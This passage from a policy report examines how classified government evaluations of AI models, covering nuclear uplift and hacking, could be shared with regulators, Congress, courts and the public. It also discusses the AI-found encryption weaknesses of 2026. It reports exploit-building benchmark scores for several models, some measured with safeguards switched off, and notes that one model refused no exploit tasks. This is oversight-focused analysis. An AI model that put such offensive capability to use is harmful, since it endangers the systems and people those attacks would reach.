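A classification reviewer would probably accept the date and the version readily. The wording and the scope are harder to clear, because a list of what the testers covered suggests what they consider worth testing, and the month in the first row might come from intelligence about a real group. The reviewer could make only those two rows less specific, and the statement would still be far more useful than the bare claim. It should also expire, perhaps after six months, or when the developer trains the model further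 or someone publishes a new way to get more capability out of it.

Regulators could be misled if agencies let developers publish favourable findings but keep unfavourable ones secret. They would see only the favourable findings, and could not tell whether a model with no published finding had done badly or had never been tested. Testers could avoid this by issuing a statement on every model they examine and sending the unfavourable ones to regulators in confidence, because publishing those would show bomb-makers which models could help them.

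### Two bodies that oversee secret sites

A civilian body in the United States and another in Britain already assess sites that hold nuclear weapons secrets. Both have staff with security clearances, but only one can issue orders.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate. The Board has up to five members and a staff of roughly a hundred, some of whom work permanently at the sites. It sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it can't fine anyone or close a building.

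The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has access to classified information but can still publish safety findings. In 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose people off the site to a radiation dose more than a hundred times the Department of Energy's guideline, and the Secretary of Energy accepted its recommendation. The Board could publish the warning because the danger came from the building and the amount of plutonium, which it could describe without revealing warhead designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can likewise explain its safety findings on enrichment plants without revealing classified details.

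In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see and whom it could talk to. Congress then amended the law to state that the Board should have prompt and unfettered access to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. An AI assessor that relied on an agency's cooperation, with no statutory right of access, would have had little basis for contesting such an order.

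The Board's limits matter just as much for AI. Its founding law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its oversight, although the Board can see weapons information when it needs to. So the most successful American example of cleared outside oversight does not cover how a weapon works or what would help someone make one, which is the kind of secret an AI test depends on.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where the Atomic Weapons Establishment makes and maintains warheads. Unlike the American board, it can attach conditions to a licence, order improvements and prosecute. In 2018 the establishment was fined £1 million after the Office prosecuted it over an electrical accident at Aldermaston. The Office also reports regularly to a committee of local representatives on leaks, inspections and repairs, without revealing anything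 about warheads.

Britain splits safety regulation of its nuclear weapons sites between a civilian office, which covers the site, and a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence, which covers the weapon. The civilian inspectors need to know what a warhead accident could do to the building and the people nearby, and for some of that they depend on the defence side's analysis. They are roughly in the position of someone reviewing a safety case that contains a secret claim, except that they hold clearances, can ask follow-up questions and can refuse permission if the answers are poor. The power to refuse probably does more than the clearances to keep the defence side forthcoming. A US state's Attorney General could ask a court to penalise an AI developer for a misleading statement, but the state has no similar power over the laboratory that supplied the claim.

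### What courts require of secret evidence

A regulator that acts on a classified finding may have to defend its decision in court. American courts have let agencies withhold classified evidence from the companies they act against, provided the companies get the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it.

The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon close to a US Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had lost property without due process. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence the officials had relied on, and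 a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges found they could still consider whether the procedure was fair.

In *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022), the same court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke a Chinese-owned carrier's permission to operate in the United States. The company wanted a hearing with live witnesses, but the judges decided that an exchange of written arguments was enough. They also found that the unclassified record was enough to support the decision, so they did not need to rely on the classified material. An agency that can support its decision with unclassified evidence is much less vulnerable to a challenge over its use of classified evidence.

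The Supreme Court took a similar course in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a challenge to an act of Congress that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had filed classified evidence in the appeals court that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. The justices upheld the law and said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed the decision to set the secret evidence aside and wrote that using such evidence in court raised "obvious constitutional concerns". The Court therefore did not decide how far a case may rest on evidence that one side never sees.

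The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models did not describe the danger, and these rulings would have helped the company somewhat in a challenge. The export control statute exempts the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, as the investment law did in *Ralls*, but Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim. It would have had to show that it lost something the law counts as property, which is harder for a company that wants to export than for one that owns a wind farm, as Ralls did. If it had succeeded, the department would have had to give it the unclassified basis for the decision and a chance to reply.

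State regulators are in a weaker position than federal ones. An Attorney General who sued a developer for a false statement about nuclear uplift would have to prove in open court that the statement was false, but the proof would be classified. The federal government, which alone can assert the state secrets privilege, could use it to withhold that proof. The developer would also have a good defence, because all three laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, and a letter from the NNSA would be strong evidence of both. The case would then depend on the letter's wording. If the letter was vague, a company could exaggerate it with little risk of being caught. If it specified the version, date and scope, the state could use two public documents to prove that a company had applied it to a different model.

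### Four ways to bring in a regulator

| Option | What the regulator learns | What it needs from Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a few staff | The finding, perhaps the evidence | Sponsorship, and a decision that they need to know | They can't explain the finding to colleagues or a court |
| Cleared intermediary certifies | That an independent expert checked the test | A statute or contract giving the intermediary access | Few qualified bodies, and federal agencies pay most of them |
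| Standard unclassified verdict | A short statement on each model | A classification review of the template and each statement | The evidence stays out of sight |
| Secret annex in a secure room | Everything in the annex | Clearances, a room and time | Slow, and closed to foreign regulators |

The most obvious step is to clear a few of the regulators' staff. Under a programme that President Obama set up by order in 2010, federal agencies sponsor clearances for state and local officials, normally at Secret level, mostly to share warnings about terrorism. California and Illinois put emergency management agencies in charge of their AI laws, and these agencies deal with such threats and probably have a few cleared staff already. New York chose its financial regulator, which is less likely to have any. But Anthropic's first test for nuclear risks took place in a Top Secret environment, and Restricted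 Data has its own access rules, so many of these officials would still lack access. If a federal agency refused a clearance, the state would have little recourse, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally not second-guess such refusals.

Another limitation is that the only cleared official in a small office might know that a model had done badly but be unable to tell the director why the office should act. That official could still ask the laboratory good questions and notice if an unclassified statement was misleading, so clearing one person is worthwhile.

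A cleared intermediary does better at this, because its whole job is to check the evidence and it can publish a conclusion under its own name. The safety board's warning about Los Alamos is the example to follow. Illinois already has half of this arrangement, since its auditors can read material the state may not, and it could require at least one cleared auditor for any safety case that relies on a federal finding. That auditor would still need a federal agency to grant access to the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists proposal to use federally funded research centres would provide cleared staff and secure rooms. But the centres' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so a state couldn't simply hire one, and under the proposal their reports go to their sponsoring agencies. Congress or the Defense Department would have to require them to send regulators an unclassified certificate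 as well.

The NRC uses the secret annex, which suits a regulator that can refuse a licence and has a year to decide. An AI office without that power or that much time would struggle to use an annex before the next model came out. The annex would be most valuable in a dispute, for instance when a developer insists that its model passed and the state has reason to doubt it, or when a judge wants to read the evidence alone.

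That leaves the standard unclassified statement as the only option that all of these regulators could use soon, including the AI Office in Brussels, which can't expect clearances from Washington. Outsiders can't verify such a statement, but an intermediary could largely fix that by checking a sample each year against the classified record. The federal agencies would have to agree on a template once, then review a page or so for each model. New York could start without them by requiring developers to file any statement they receive and to say when they have received none. Money need not be an obstacle, because New York charges large developers a share of its office's running costs, and Illinois plans to do the same.

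## What Congress and the public are told

Most legislators and nearly all of the public know only what federal agencies choose to publish about their AI tests. Until June 2026 the main publisher was the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. Its September 2025 and May 2026 reports compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

### The pause on public reports

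On 9 June, a week after President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of them. The officials reportedly acted amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

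In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". The senator argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The letter did not object to the classified benchmark, and all its examples of useful reports were about Chinese models.

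CAISI soon resumed publishing on Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so it probably came out in the second half of the month. The joint report with Britain on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

The GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. One test measured how far a model could get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. The centre ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Within weeks of the reported pause, it had therefore told the public how well a model that Anthropic had withheld from general sale could attack a browser.

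It is unclear whether the centre has resumed publishing reports that are mainly about an American model. It had published few before the pause. The fullest covered the joint tests with Britain of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The public never saw most of the centre's evaluations, so the pause may have changed less than the dispute suggested.

### The arguments over publication

Hickok (2026) opposes the administration's approach in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark, which is to stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing scores is also risky, because a spy agency could use a public ranking to see which model is most worth stealing.

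These reasons don't explain the pattern of publication since June. The public can read that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model and that it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone can download it. Only Anthropic's chosen partners have access to Mythos Preview. If publishing scores were dangerous in itself, officials would have more reason to suppress the report on the Chinese model than one on an American model. Protecting American companies' trade secrets, or keeping their cooperation, may be a better explanation.

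The argument for hiding test questions is stronger. The centre wrote one of its software tests itself and published the scores but not the test, so that developers couldn't train on it.

Hickok's main objection is that smaller companies, academics and journalists can't learn where the hacking threshold lies, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. The framework for developers is also unpublished. When the government evaluates drugs, vehicles or environmental permits, it publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can later examine. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

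Outsiders benefit when the centre publishes its evaluations. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives businesses choosing a model a second opinion to compare with the seller's. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its private software test the centre found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can also correct the government. The centre acknowledged that its scores on a public coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budget. Outsiders can rerun that benchmark on GLM-5.2 to see how much these differences matter, but they can't rerun the NSA's secret benchmark.

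### What Congress, auditors and citizens can demand

Hickok complains that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and leaves no way to get the benchmark or its results through freedom of information requests. This description is fair, but Congress and its auditors have powers that don't depend on the order.

Under the National Security Act, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks would clearly count. Testing a company's model before release might not, but the committees help set the NSA's budget and can ask anyway. Their members have access to classified information by virtue of their office and don't need clearances, but their staff do. For nuclear-related tests of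 AI, the armed services committees are the more natural place to ask, since they oversee the NNSA's weapons work.

A member of Congress who learns that a model did badly in classified tests can't tell voters, or most colleagues on the committees that would draft an AI law. Senate rules let the intelligence committee vote to disclose a secret, and the full Senate decides if the president objects, but senators have been very reluctant to use these rules. When Senator Mark Warner described in June what Mythos had done to the NSA's systems, an official disputed his account, and neither could publish the evidence that would have settled the dispute.

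The GAO has staff with security clearances and a legal right to agencies' records. It can sue to get them, except where they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must cooperate with the GAO but may withhold some information about their core work, including analytical techniques. Auditors would therefore have the least power to get records at the NSA, which helps run the hacking benchmark.

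GAO auditors could do much more at the Commerce Department's centre, and probably at the NNSA, whose weapons programmes the GAO has audited for decades. They could find out how many models each agency tested, how many specialists it used, and how often its findings arrived before a model's release. The GAO often writes a public version of a classified report, and a public version here would provide much of the summary that Hickok finds missing. A committee chair could request such a report without new legislation.

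Anyone can file a freedom of information request, but it reveals the least. Besides classified records, agencies may withhold companies' confidential business information. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its functions and activities, even when it is unclassified. A request can't obtain the benchmark, the threshold or the scores. A request to the Commerce Department might produce redacted testing agreements or, if anyone wrote it down, the instruction to stop publishing. Officials can usually withhold the advice that led to a decision, but that exemption doesn't cover the decision itself.

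In June, the Brennan Center described Congress as "missing in action". It pointed out that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority, and that hearings on the risks could supply the evidence for binding standards.

### The encryption findings

In 2026 the government had to decide what to tell the public about a dangerous finding from AI companies' own tests. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately on unreleased models, found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies reported them to the government. VandeHei reported that private discussions began in the summer and that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

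Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News.

The companies owned this finding, so they were apparently free to publish it under the general secrecy order of 2009, which covers only government information. They chose instead to consult officials closely on "what to disclose and when", as Anthropic (2026) put it in a joint statement with OpenAI.

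In 1981 a study group of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them, and American cryptographers accepted this. The clearance rules that the agency is now considering would go much further. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to see their own work because it had been classified.

The public learned about the weaknesses over less than a week:

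- **30 November.** Anthropic publishes papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. This was a separate discovery.
- **2 December.** The NSA (2026) tells the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. Together with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it also announces that there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies back the advice.
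- **3 December.** NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, expresses confidence in its post-quantum standards but doesn't name any algorithm that is at risk.
- **5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found the weaknesses, and state that the post-quantum standards don't share them.

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates they discovered the flaws. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

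### What people guessed

Without full details, outsiders immediately began offering their own interpretations. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods that secure most web traffic, could be at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

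Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, but suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve as a stopgap. The NSA did not describe the methods as broken, and none was approved for national security systems anyway. But Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the guidance that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.

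The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a term cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. If these guesses are right, the specialists best able to exploit the guidance learned the most from it, while ordinary users heard only rumours.

Publishing the lattice papers led to a much calmer discussion. Anthropic had shown them to outside cryptographers beforehand, and experts who read them judged the result interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The comparison is imperfect, because publishing an attack on encryption that banks use today is far more dangerous than publishing one that needs a quantum computer nobody has built.

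Still, officials could have reduced the confusion by stating clearly that there were two discoveries, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did after a briefing from the NSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the secret discovery new and valid, and that the centre explained that the discovery concerned other algorithms now in use.

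### What the delay cost and saved

Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they can break the encryption, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting it. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, has a rule that if data must stay secret for *X* years, switching to new encryption takes *Y* years, and a working attack is *Z* years away, some data is exposed whenever *X* + *Y* > *Z*.

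Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for five years, switching encryption takes four years, and an attack that can read the messages arrives in eight. Everything the hospital sends in the last year before the switch will become readable too soon. If a four-month delay in warning the hospital makes it start switching four months later, that period grows from 12 months to 16. The delay extends the period by at most its own length, and has no effect if the attack arrives late enough.

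A few months also matter less when the move takes years. A June order from Trump had already given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems. But people who know the secret seem to think speed matters. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Other organisations have to decide how fast to move without knowing what persuaded the two companies.

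Secrecy gave agencies and large companies time to agree on advice before attackers knew where to look, and no attack using the findings has come to light. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. The value of secrecy depends on nobody else finding the same weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed. They also point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

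Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause in research, according to one of Reuters' sources, who also noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, so they are a poor measure of the gap in cryptography, but if that gap is similar, the pause used up about two-thirds of it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. Officials could reply that the pause at least kept the companies from producing more results that spies could steal.

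The vague announcements also unsettled people. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and an American official said that "People don’t need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Soghoian (2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*) worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and knock out important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as its public voice. Naming the affected algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also tell rival researchers where to look, though Valsorda's and Schneier's posts have already given them a good idea.

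Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, since an agency that breaks codes would have had a reason to keep them secret. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The intelligence committees could ask the agency, and could also ask both companies for the discovery dates they have withheld, which outsiders need to work out how long the public went without a warning.
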